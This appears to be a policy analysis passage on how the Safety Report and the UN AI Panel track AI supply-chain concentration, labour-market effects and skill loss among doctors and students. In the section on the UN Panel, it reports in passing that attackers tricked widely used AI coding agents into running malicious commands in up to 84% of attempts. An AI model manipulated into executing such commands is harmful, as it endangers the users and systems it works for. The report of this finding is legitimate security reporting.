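The change also broke the limited series of measurements. In 2025 the Safety Report put the three largest cloud companies' combined market share at 67%. In 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the top three had "over 60%". That would be true whether the share had risen to 75%, fallen to 61% or stayed the same, so readers can't tell from the two reports whether dependence on the big cloud companies is growing.

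One data series did continue between the assessments, more or less by luck. Bengio and colleagues and the Panel both report how many "notable" AI models each country produced, based on criteria such as performance, citations, number of users and training cost. For 2025, the Panel counts 59 models from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, so the American share fell from 64.5% in 2024 to 55%, while China's rose from 24% to 33%.

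The comparison works because both bodies took their numbers from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Index records where developers build models, not who relies on them, so it does not measure dependence. But the comparison shows that an assessment can keep a series going with little effort. The Safety Report could have dropped its section on concentration and still printed the cloud figure each year, from the same source, in a single line. Dividing the work was defensible, but dropping the figure without arranging for the Panel to continue it was a mistake.

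### What the UN Panel counts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examines the whole supply chain in more detail than the Safety Report did. At several steps, one company has 80% or more of the world market. ASML, in Europe, makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. TSMC, in East Asia, manufactures the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA, in the United States, designs most AI chips. In each of three other markets, the three largest firms together hold over 60%: high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), cloud computing, and access to AI models over the internet.

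The Panel also reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. These percentages are based on location, so a cluster in Ireland would count towards the rest of the world even if an American company owned it. They understate how far other countries depend on American firms, and they leave out clusters kept secret by their owners.

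Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The Panel concludes that firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. It worries that dominant suppliers can charge high prices, that countries which tax labour may lose revenue if income shifts to the owners of AI, and that concentrated control over data and computing could weaken democracy.

The Panel pays more attention to dependence between countries than to dependence within them. It finds that most UN member states rely on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. A country that uses foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. The Panel refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", meaning that a supplier country could threaten to cut others off. Wider access to computing power and support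 for regional development would weaken that threat. Models that users can download and run on their own machines would also weaken it, because the producer cannot take them back, but the producer cannot stop people from misusing them either.

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered part of this subject in its section on the research divide, which warned that researchers in poorer countries depend on North American and Chinese companies for computing power and models. The 2026 edition dropped that section as well, so the Panel has covered a subject that the Safety Report now lacks.

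The Panel doesn't discuss accidental simultaneous failure. Its closest remark is that the concentration of advanced AI in a few companies and countries poses "reliability and accessibility issues globally", but it doesn't say what those issues are. It also warns that reliance on a few systems could make knowledge and culture more uniform, but this concerns what the models produce while they are working.

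The omission is odd because the Panel has evidence that points towards the problem. It reports that attackers tricked widely used AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. It also reports that an AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used worldwide. Everyone who relied on FFmpeg had the same weakness without knowing it. The Panel treats both findings as matters of cybersecurity and does not consider what would happen if a hospital, a bank and an ambulance service all relied on the same flawed AI model.

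Deliberate withdrawal and accidental failure call for different precautions, although a defender of the Panel could say that the threat of withdrawal covers both, since a country that is cut off loses all its foreign AI services at once. The effect on patients would be the same whether a government or a software bug switched off triage. But while a country can reduce the risk of coercion by buying from a friendly supplier, a fire at that supplier's data centre could still interrupt its services.

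Later publications could fill the gap. The Panel lists the global AI supply chain among the subjects that need further investigation, and it plans thematic briefs on topics such as the environment, child safety, governance instruments and the use of AI in financial markets. The financial markets brief could cover shared suppliers in banking, but none of the named briefs is about single points of failure in general.

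### Why market shares are a poor guide

The UN Panel's figures rank the steps of the supply chain by how few firms control them. Ranking the steps by how soon a hospital would notice that a supplier had stopped gives a different order. The last column of this table is inferred from how each product works and does not come from the Panel.

| Step | Concentration | If supply stopped today |
|---|---|---|
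| Machines for printing the finest circuits | One firm has 80% or more | Chip factories carry on with the machines they own |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | One firm has 80% or more | Chips already in use keep working, but new ones run short |
| Design of AI chips | One firm has 80% or more | Chips already in use keep working, but new ones run short |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms have over 60% | New AI chips run short |
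| Cloud computing | Three firms have over 60% | Services that run there stop at once |
| Access to models over the internet | Three firms have over 60% | Products that call the model stop at once |

Failures at the most concentrated steps would take the longest to reach a patient. Those steps matter a great deal for the growth of AI and the balance of power between countries, but a fault at a cloud company with a quarter of the market could close a triage desk within seconds.

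Market shares also weight customers by how much they spend, so a supplier with 5% of the market may look unimportant even if its customers include every ambulance dispatcher in the country.

Economists often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add the squares. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

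An example with 100 hospitals shows what the index captures. Each hospital's AI system is offline 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, so on average one hospital is offline at any given moment, however many suppliers there are. If every hospital has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, ten or more hospitals are offline together for only about two seconds a year, but if all 100 share one supplier, they are all offline together for about 88 hours a year.

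Each hospital's own records would look the same whether the hospitals used separate suppliers or shared one. The difference would appear only when a hospital had an outage and tried to send patients elsewhere, because a nearby hospital would almost certainly be working if it used a separate supplier, but never if it used the same one.

The table adds two cases in which 40 of the hospitals use the first of the four firms above, 30 use the second, 20 the third and 10 the fourth.

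| Suppliers | Index | Average number of hospitals offline | Time per year with at least half offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate firms | 100 | 1 | Practically none |
| Four firms that fail independently | 3,000 | 1 | About 3.5 hours |
| Four firms in one data centre that causes all their downtime | 3,000 | 1 | About 88 hours |
| One firm | 10,000 | 1 | About 88 hours |

As long as the firms fail independently, the index is exactly proportional to the variance of the number of hospitals offline, a measure of how much that number varies around its average of one. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × the index, or about 1 for the separate firms, 30 for the four independent firms and 99 for the single firm. Concentration is therefore related to single points of failure.

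The third row shows a risk that the index doesn't measure. When the four firms share a data centre, the hospitals are as exposed as they would be under a monopoly, but the index is unchanged. Distillation could have a similar effect even without a shared data centre. If four firms trained their models on the answers of the same larger model, all four models might have the same blind spot, even though a regulator would see a market with more competition than before.

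The index can also overstate the harm an outage would do, because market shares don't measure whether buyers have a backup. Suppose all 100 hospitals buy from one firm, but each can switch within a minute to a simpler model on its own computers. The index would be 10,000, the highest possible, yet an outage at the firm would do little harm.

### What a map of dependencies would need

A map of dependencies would trace each important service back through everything it needs to run. Suppose three hospitals buy triage software from three different vendors. The first vendor's product uses model X in data centre P. The second uses model Y, also in data centre P. The third uses model X in data centre Q. Unlike a list of vendors, the map would show that a fault in model X would stop the software at the first and third hospitals, and that a fire at data centre P would stop it at the first and second.

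The record for each hospital would therefore have to name the product, the model and its version, the company that runs the model and the data centre where it runs. It would also need less visible components, such as the service that checks passwords or the network that routes requests, since a failure in any of these can take down several products at once. Contracts and software change often, so each entry needs a date.

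The map also has to cover alternatives. For each service, it would need to show what staff would use if the service failed, what that backup depends on, how long they could manage with it, and whether it could cope if every other customer switched to it at the same time.

With such a map, an analyst could calculate the concentration index separately for each layer. If the firms with 30% and 20% of the market rented from the same data centre, and the other two each had their own, the index would be 3,000 by firm but 40² + 50² + 10² = 4,200 by data centre. Better still, the analyst could look for the single failure that would stop the most hospitals, and report how many and for how long. Those figures measure a single point of failure directly, and a monitor could publish them every year.

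Some of the methods already exist. Bengio and colleagues list "ecosystem monitoring" among the ways to manage AI risks, which includes tracking hardware, where models and data come from, and how people use them. They also describe system safety analysis, an engineering method for finding dangers in how components depend on one another. Researchers discuss both mainly as ways to make AI systems safer, so a monitor would have to extend them to the hospitals and banks that use those systems.

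Publishing a complete map would be dangerous, because an attacker could use it to choose which data centre to target. The monitor would probably have to keep the details confidential and release only totals. Outsiders could then check its method but not its data, which is a drawback for a body that depends on scientific trust.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours on the same day. Judging by market shares, they are competing products from three companies, and a hospital that had signed up for two of them would have seemed well protected. It remains unclear whether the failures were connected, and this can't be determined from market shares.

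Complaint data help a little in estimating how often AI services would fail together. In the Ookla count for the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 days of unusually heavy complaints, while the three other AI services had 12 between them. If ChatGPT and Grok each have about four such days in a 90-day quarter, and Claude, ChatGPT and Grok fail independently, the chance that all three have heavy complaints on the same day is 39/90 × 4/90 × 4/90. That is about one day in 1,170, or roughly once every three years.

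This estimate is crude because it counts failures on the same day, and failures within the same few hours would be rarer. But services tend to fail when they are busiest, which makes coincidences more common. People who give up on one chatbot may also rush to another and overload it, and then the failures would be connected without having a common cause. Still, an event that could happen by chance every few years is not good evidence of a shared weakness.

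Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, so Claude could have been running in the Memphis centre whose outage disrupted Grok. A map of dependencies could have shown within minutes whether it was. If so, a common cause would have been likely, and any hospital that used Grok as its backup for Claude could have learned from the map beforehand that one fault might disable both. If Claude was running elsewhere, investigators could have ruled out that explanation and looked for another.

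Even then, they would have known only why the services failed. They would have had to ask the customers how much depended on those services.

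## Tracking effects on jobs

An organisation that relies on AI may hire fewer people, so employment figures are an obvious place to look for growing dependence. Labour is also the only systemic risk that every edition of the Safety Report covers, and the UN Panel covers it too. Successive assessments still don't form a time series on labour, though it is probably the subject most likely to have one. The figures that reappear come from the same old studies, and the most important new finding is reported without a number.

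### Three accounts of the labour market

| | Safety Report, January 2025 | Safety Report, February 2026 | Preliminary Report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Which jobs could AI affect, and how quickly? | Has AI changed employment yet, and for whom? | Who captures the gains from AI, and what happens to workers? |
| Main indicators | Share of jobs exposed to AI; use of AI by firms and workers; freelance writing jobs | The same, plus employment by age and hiring of juniors | Employment of young Americans; hours, wages and hiring in Denmark; growth forecasts |
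| Conclusion | AI will probably transform many jobs and displace workers | No clear effect on total employment, but declines among young workers in exposed jobs | Early evidence is mixed and depends on institutions |
| Stated confidence | Size and timing uncertain | Evidence early and mixed; size and timing uncertain | Evidence leans towards rich countries, large firms and formal work |

None of the three gives a probability or a graded level of confidence for its conclusion, so a reader can't tell whether the experts have become more certain.

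A job is "exposed" to AI if AI could perform or help with its tasks, whether or not any employer uses it that way. The January 2025 edition put the exposed share at 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Bengio and colleagues repeated both percentages a year later. They also repeated that about 18% of American businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 1.4% in construction and agriculture, and that writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Because they reprinted the old construction figure, comparing the editions doesn't show whether builders adopted more AI during that year.

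In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024, and that by the middle of 2025 the share had reached 46%. This is a fairer comparison than one between the 46% and the 24% reported in the January 2025 edition, because the 24% counted only workers who used generative AI at least once a week, while the 46% has no minimum frequency of use.

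The January 2025 edition advised governments to watch AI use by sector, the distribution of wages, new kinds of job and the skills employers want. Later editions could have tracked each of these with a single number, updated in every edition. Instead, the 2026 edition noted that researchers had done little work on which new jobs AI creates.

The 2026 edition improved on its predecessor by shifting its focus from AI's possible effects on jobs towards what had happened to jobs. This is useful in a scientific assessment, but it doesn't produce a time series.

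In its chapter on the economy, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeats none of these figures. It gives only half a sentence each to what has happened to employment in the United States and Denmark. It reports that young Americans' employment in exposed occupations has declined relative to others, without giving the size of the decline, and that effects on hours, wages and hiring in Denmark are near zero. The underlying papers largely agree, although the two results sound contradictory.

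### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

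Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people into the exposed jobs, while the rate at which young people left those jobs fell.

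Earlier versions of the paper had lower headline figures. The first, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised it to 16%. Both figures adjust for shocks to individual firms, but the latest figure of 19% does not, so comparing them with it is misleading. On the new measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points, not six, over the next eleven months.

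A monitor that changes its method should recalculate its old figures using the new one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks these trends with ADP and is closer to continuous monitoring than anything in the two assessments.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole 19%. Jobs more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9. In a sample that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same control shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are better. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the control removes part of AI's effect.

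The firms in the payroll data are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data over the same period. The national effect could therefore be much smaller than the payroll figure suggests.

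The aftermath of the pandemic is a less convincing explanation. Occupations exposed to AI boomed in 2020 and then fell back, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs, and the gap has kept widening since. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and do not appear where people mainly use it to support their work. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still present their results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused.

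### Chatbot users in Danish registers

The Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), compares outcomes for people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those for similar ones that did not. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountancy, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

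Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If an accountant who uses a chatbot and a similar accountant who doesn't both earn 4% more than before chatbots arrived, the estimated effect is zero. The estimates for earnings and hours centred on zero and were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%.

The main figure changed between versions here too. The earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%. The limit rose to 2% because the margin of error widened, not because the effect of AI doubled.

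Both assessments describe the study too broadly. Bengio and colleagues cite it as evidence about overall employment, and the UN Panel refers to "near-zero macroeconomic effects". But comparing adopters with non-adopters within 11 occupations can't show how AI affected the Danish economy as a whole, because the comparison misses anything that affected both groups equally.

### How both can be right

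Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of early-career workers fell in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers any more than other workplaces did.

Suppose two accountancy firms each used to hire ten graduates a year. One adopts a chatbot and the other doesn't, but both cut their intake to eight. A study comparing accountancy with less exposed occupations, as the American one does, would find a 20% fall in graduate hiring, while a study comparing the two firms would find no difference.

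AI could still explain the fall at both firms. The one without a chatbot may be holding off on hiring until it knows what AI can do, or losing clients who now do their own accounts with AI. Or something unrelated to AI may have affected the whole profession. The Danish result counts against the simplest explanation, that firms bring in chatbots and then need fewer graduates, but it can't show which of the others is right.

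The comparison is also less clear because about 40% of workers at Danish workplaces with no AI initiative had used chatbots at work. The Danish records end in December 2024, 18 months before the American ones, and AI agents became far better at doing long tasks alone during those months, so the Danish study is good evidence about chatbots in their first two years but weak evidence about agents.

The two studies therefore agree that young people in exposed occupations have lost ground, though how much of that is due to AI remains open, so "mixed" is a poor summary of them. The version of the Danish paper that reports this agreement appeared in March 2026, a month after the second full Safety Report but almost four months before the *Preliminary Report*.

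### The missing office jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, November 2026) describes a new estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued along its path from 2005 to 2019. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, rather than to layoffs.

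According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), RAISE US's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It is hard to say which way this would bias the estimate. AI companies may prefer a low estimate of job losses, but an organisation that exists to retrain displaced workers has more to do if losses are high.

The larger problem is the baseline, because nobody can observe what the trend would have been without AI. If that trend had been just 0.2 percentage points a year slower after 2019, the expected number of jobs would be about half a million lower after seven years, and a third of the gap would disappear.

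White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This comparison doesn't rely on a projected trend, so it is firmer evidence that something has changed. But the researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree, and a national total can't separate their effects from AI's.

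Their figures on job advertisements are slightly better evidence of the cause. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed across the economy. However, that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when industries that use AI widely may have overhired more than others. Advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because AI makes it easier for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

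The new study makes it more likely that the American slowdown extends beyond ADP's clients, but it does not show how much of the slowdown AI caused. To learn that, researchers would need to know which employers adopted AI and when, as the Danish researchers did, and track hiring at both those employers and their competitors.

Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations where people use AI most, but found no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found a large gap in young people's employment and little difference in base pay.

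Averaging across ages may explain part of the conflict. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so their losses could easily be missed in an average for all ages. Base pay also excludes bonuses and overtime, which employers might cut first. A monitor would need to track pay and employment separately for each age group.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

The UN Panel compares these weak current effects with forecasts that vary enormously. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital). Middle estimates have GDP 5% to 7% higher after ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks.

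The Panel also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, whose median forecast was about 1.2% a year by 2030, and up to 2% if AI advances rapidly. The Panel describes these figures as AI's contribution to productivity in its main text, but as productivity growth in a footnote, which would include every other source of improvement. An AI contribution of 1.2% a year would be more than ten times the low-end forecast, but total growth of 1.2% could include almost nothing from AI.

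The summary also contains smaller slips. The Panel's chapter on the economy says that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940, but the summary gives the year as 1945 and does not mention that the figure is for the United States.

The two bodies give different reasons why forecasts differ. According to Bengio and colleagues, many disagreements among economists depend on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. The Panel reports that most disagreement in the survey remained even when experts assumed the same progress in AI, because they differed over how labour markets would adjust to it. Both explanations can be true, since the survey covers only the next few years and the first explanation concerns the long run.

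Better measurements of AI's abilities would do little to narrow the range over the next few years. Evidence on how employers change hiring, pay and the division of work would narrow it more. Small effects today do not rule out large ones later, as the slow gains from electrifying factories showed.

### Dependence without job losses

Even perfect employment data would not show how much work would stop if the AI did, which is the main thing a monitor of dependence needs to know. Suppose two tax offices each start with 12 staff, and each person completes 20 returns a week. AI raises this to 30. One office keeps its staff and takes on new clients, while the other keeps the same clients and cuts its staff to eight.

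| | Before AI | Office that took on clients | Office that cut staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Returns completed per week | 240 | 360 | 240 |
| Change in employment | – | None | Down by a third |
| Returns the staff could complete without AI | 240 | 240 | 160 |
| Returns left undone if the AI stopped | 0 | 120 (a third) | 80 (a third) |

The offices depend on AI equally, though only one has lost jobs. The share of work left undone without AI is 1 − u/a, where u is the amount of work a person completes without AI and a is the amount the same person completes with it. This is 1 − 20/30, or one third, in each office, because the number of staff cancels out. If the staff lost some of their skill and could complete only 16 returns each without AI, the share would rise to 47% with no change in employment.

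Denmark in 2024 looked more like the office that took on clients. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and recorded hours did not change. The lack of a measured effect on jobs is therefore compatible with growing dependence, though probably not much at that stage. In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the average time saved at 3%, so losing the chatbots would have left roughly 3% of users' work undone.

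Larger productivity gains would mean greater dependence. Bengio and colleagues report gains of 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. If staff filled all the time they saved with more work, the same formula implies that 13% to 23% of the work would go undone without AI. These are rough figures for particular tasks, and people can work late or drop the least important work. The figures also hold only if someone can still do the work by hand, which is not the case when AI has taken over a task completely.

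Some dependence on AI can look like an improvement in employment records. Danish chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give people access to expertise they would otherwise lack. If so, some of these workers might struggle to do their new jobs without a chatbot, but employment records would show only that they were better paid.

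The American figures on young workers may be the most useful employment data for a monitor of dependence, whatever caused the decline. An office that stops hiring graduates can manage without AI while its experienced staff remain. As they retire, fewer of its people will have learned the work, so a fall in hiring today could be an early sign of dependence ten years from now.

Measuring present dependence requires asking employers directly. Researchers could add a question to a survey like the Danish one, asking how much of last week's work staff could have finished without AI, and link the answers to the same official records. Many managers would have to guess. Switching the AI off for a day and counting the tax returns staff complete would give a better answer.

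## Tracking human reliance and loss of skill

Researchers have tested people, mainly doctors and students, without their AI and found signs that working with it can weaken their unaided skills. The studies are small and mostly short, and they measure different things. Nobody has repeated one every year on a representative sample, so neither international assessment has the data to show whether a society is losing skills, or how fast.

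### What the Safety Report means by autonomy

The 2026 edition of the Safety Report treats loss of skill as one of several risks to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It requires authenticity (having values and motives that are one's own, not the result of manipulation) and agency (being able and free to carry out one's choices). Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-control. A nurse who can no longer judge which patient is sickest without a ranking from software has lost some competence and is less able to disagree with the software.

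AI can affect autonomy through cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental work to a machine and may fall out of practice. It can also produce automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much and discount evidence against it. Some people also become emotionally dependent on chatbots, including AI companions, which developers design for emotional engagement.

Loss of skill harms people mostly when the AI stops working, whereas automation bias harms them when the AI is running but wrong. Emotional dependence could hurt people when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion they are attached to.

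The Safety Report's foreword and introduction do not explain why it began covering autonomy in the same edition that dropped its section on market concentration. Autonomy fits the aim of focusing on what scientists understand least. There was also new material to cover, as companion apps had reached tens of millions of users and a widely discussed study of skill loss among doctors had appeared in August 2025. But a companion's effects depend heavily on its design and on who uses it, so autonomy is not obviously closer to the frontier of AI capabilities than market concentration.

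### Doctors who worked without the AI again

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. The centres then used the detector only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

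Bengio and colleagues cite this study for a 6% decline. The drop was six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it meant that the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could look like lost skill. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable loss. The Safety Report is about general-purpose AI, but its clearest evidence of lost skill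 comes from this study of a specialised detector.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

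| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. AI helped the doctors while it was on, but the researchers detected no gain or loss of skill afterward.

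The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, a clinic whose detector failed permanently might face a few weeks of poorer performance rather than years of retraining.

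The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The 5-millimetre threshold would miss any decline in spotting smaller polyps. With only six experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Other results also count against a general rule that AI erodes skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may improve with practice over so long a period, which could mask a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

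### Students who never learn the skill

The Polish doctors had decades of experience to rely on, but someone who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skill. There is the same concern about firms that stop hiring graduates.

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary students in Türkiye, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes in its *Preliminary Report*. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints and guided them through the steps, and some without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice and those with the tutor did 127% better.

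When the researchers later tested the students without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one. The tutoring version reduced this harm. The UN Panel gives exact figures for the gains during practice but none for the later shortfall, which matters most for monitoring dependence. It also dates the experiment to 2025, although its reference list includes a 2024 paper on the trial, so the students used an older generation of AI.

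A school that tracked only homework marks would have thought the ordinary chatbot was a success, since the problem appeared only on the test without AI. Counting how many students used AI would not have revealed it either, because both groups used AI and their results differed.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, apparently because they offloaded more mental effort. This is much weaker evidence than the trial, because the participants rated their own thinking and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

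### Trusting advice and relying on companions

Automation bias is older than modern AI. In aviation, for example, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag, and have followed the system's advice when that advice was wrong.

In a randomised experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. In a hospital that relies on nurses to catch software mistakes, a nurse may let more errors through if overruling the software means filling in another form, even if her skills are intact. The size of the effect varies with the task, the design of the software and how far people must answer for their decisions, so the result for labelling data can't be applied directly to triage.

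Evidence on AI companions is more mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people, while others find that companions reduce loneliness or make no measurable difference. The link with loneliness may arise partly because lonely people seek out companions, and Bengio and colleagues note evidence that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. The UN Panel reports that chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human company does. This relief is a benefit, but it could also be how dependence starts.

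Severe dependence seems to affect a small share of users. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be roughly a million people if it had 700 million weekly users. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. Neither finding shows how people would cope if the service closed. Replacing a companion may be harder than replacing a hospital's triage model, because a person attached to a particular companion may not accept a substitute.

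### Why the findings do not form a trend

The UN Panel admits that the evidence on AI's effects on both individuals and groups gives snapshots, "not the cumulative trajectory". The snapshots it lists are engagement figures, documented harms and case studies.

The admission is accurate, but the Panel's examples of effects on society are civic participation, social cohesion and people's weakening ability to tell truth from falsehood, and do not include loss of skill. The Panel cites the Polish study only to support a passing remark that AI affects skill and overreliance.

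More studies like the existing ones would not necessarily show how skill loss changes over time. The Polish researchers counted adenomas and the Norwegians counted polyps above a certain size, so even these two studies of the same procedure can't be combined to show a trend. The participants were also not a representative sample. A study of nineteen doctors at four centres can show that skill loss is possible, but not how common it is among a country's doctors, let alone in other professions.

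A measure of society's reliance would also need to include how many people use the AI, how many of them would have to work without it if it failed, and how quickly their skills would return. A six-point loss matters much more if every clinic uses the detector and the loss is permanent than if only a few clinics use it.

Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people working with AI, and little access to records of how people use these systems. Even without an agreed definition, a monitor of dependence could measure whether nurses can triage patients.

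### A yearly test without AI

A monitor could draw a random sample from each profession's official register every year and give everyone sampled the same kinds of task, some with AI and some without. It should choose tasks that someone would have to do if the AI stopped working.

Testing people both with and without AI matters because the share of work that would go undone without AI can rise either when the AI improves or when people get worse at working alone. A government might respond to better AI with backup systems and to lost skill with training.

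A hospital whose nurses can't triage without AI depends on it whatever the cause, although the test would not prove that AI caused a decline in skill.

The smaller the change a monitor wants to detect, the larger the sample it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a detection rate from p to q, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each year's sample needs about 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)² examinations. The table starts from a rate of 28%. Budzyń and colleagues put the average gain from AI in 20 randomised trials at 8.1 percentage points, and the last column uses this figure to estimate how many patients would have an adenoma missed because the AI was off.

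| Fall to detect | Examinations without AI each year | Extra patients with a missed adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 810 | 65 |
| 3 points | 3,400 | 275 |
| 2 points | 7,700 | 625 |
| 1 point | 31,300 | 2,500 |

The samples would need to be somewhat larger, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The estimates of missed adenomas may be too high, since the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without. Most adenomas also never become cancer. Still, patients would bear a risk so that others could learn something, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse approval.

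Detecting a one-point loss within a single year takes 31,300 examinations, but if doctors lost a point every year, samples of 810 would probably be enough to detect the decline after six years.

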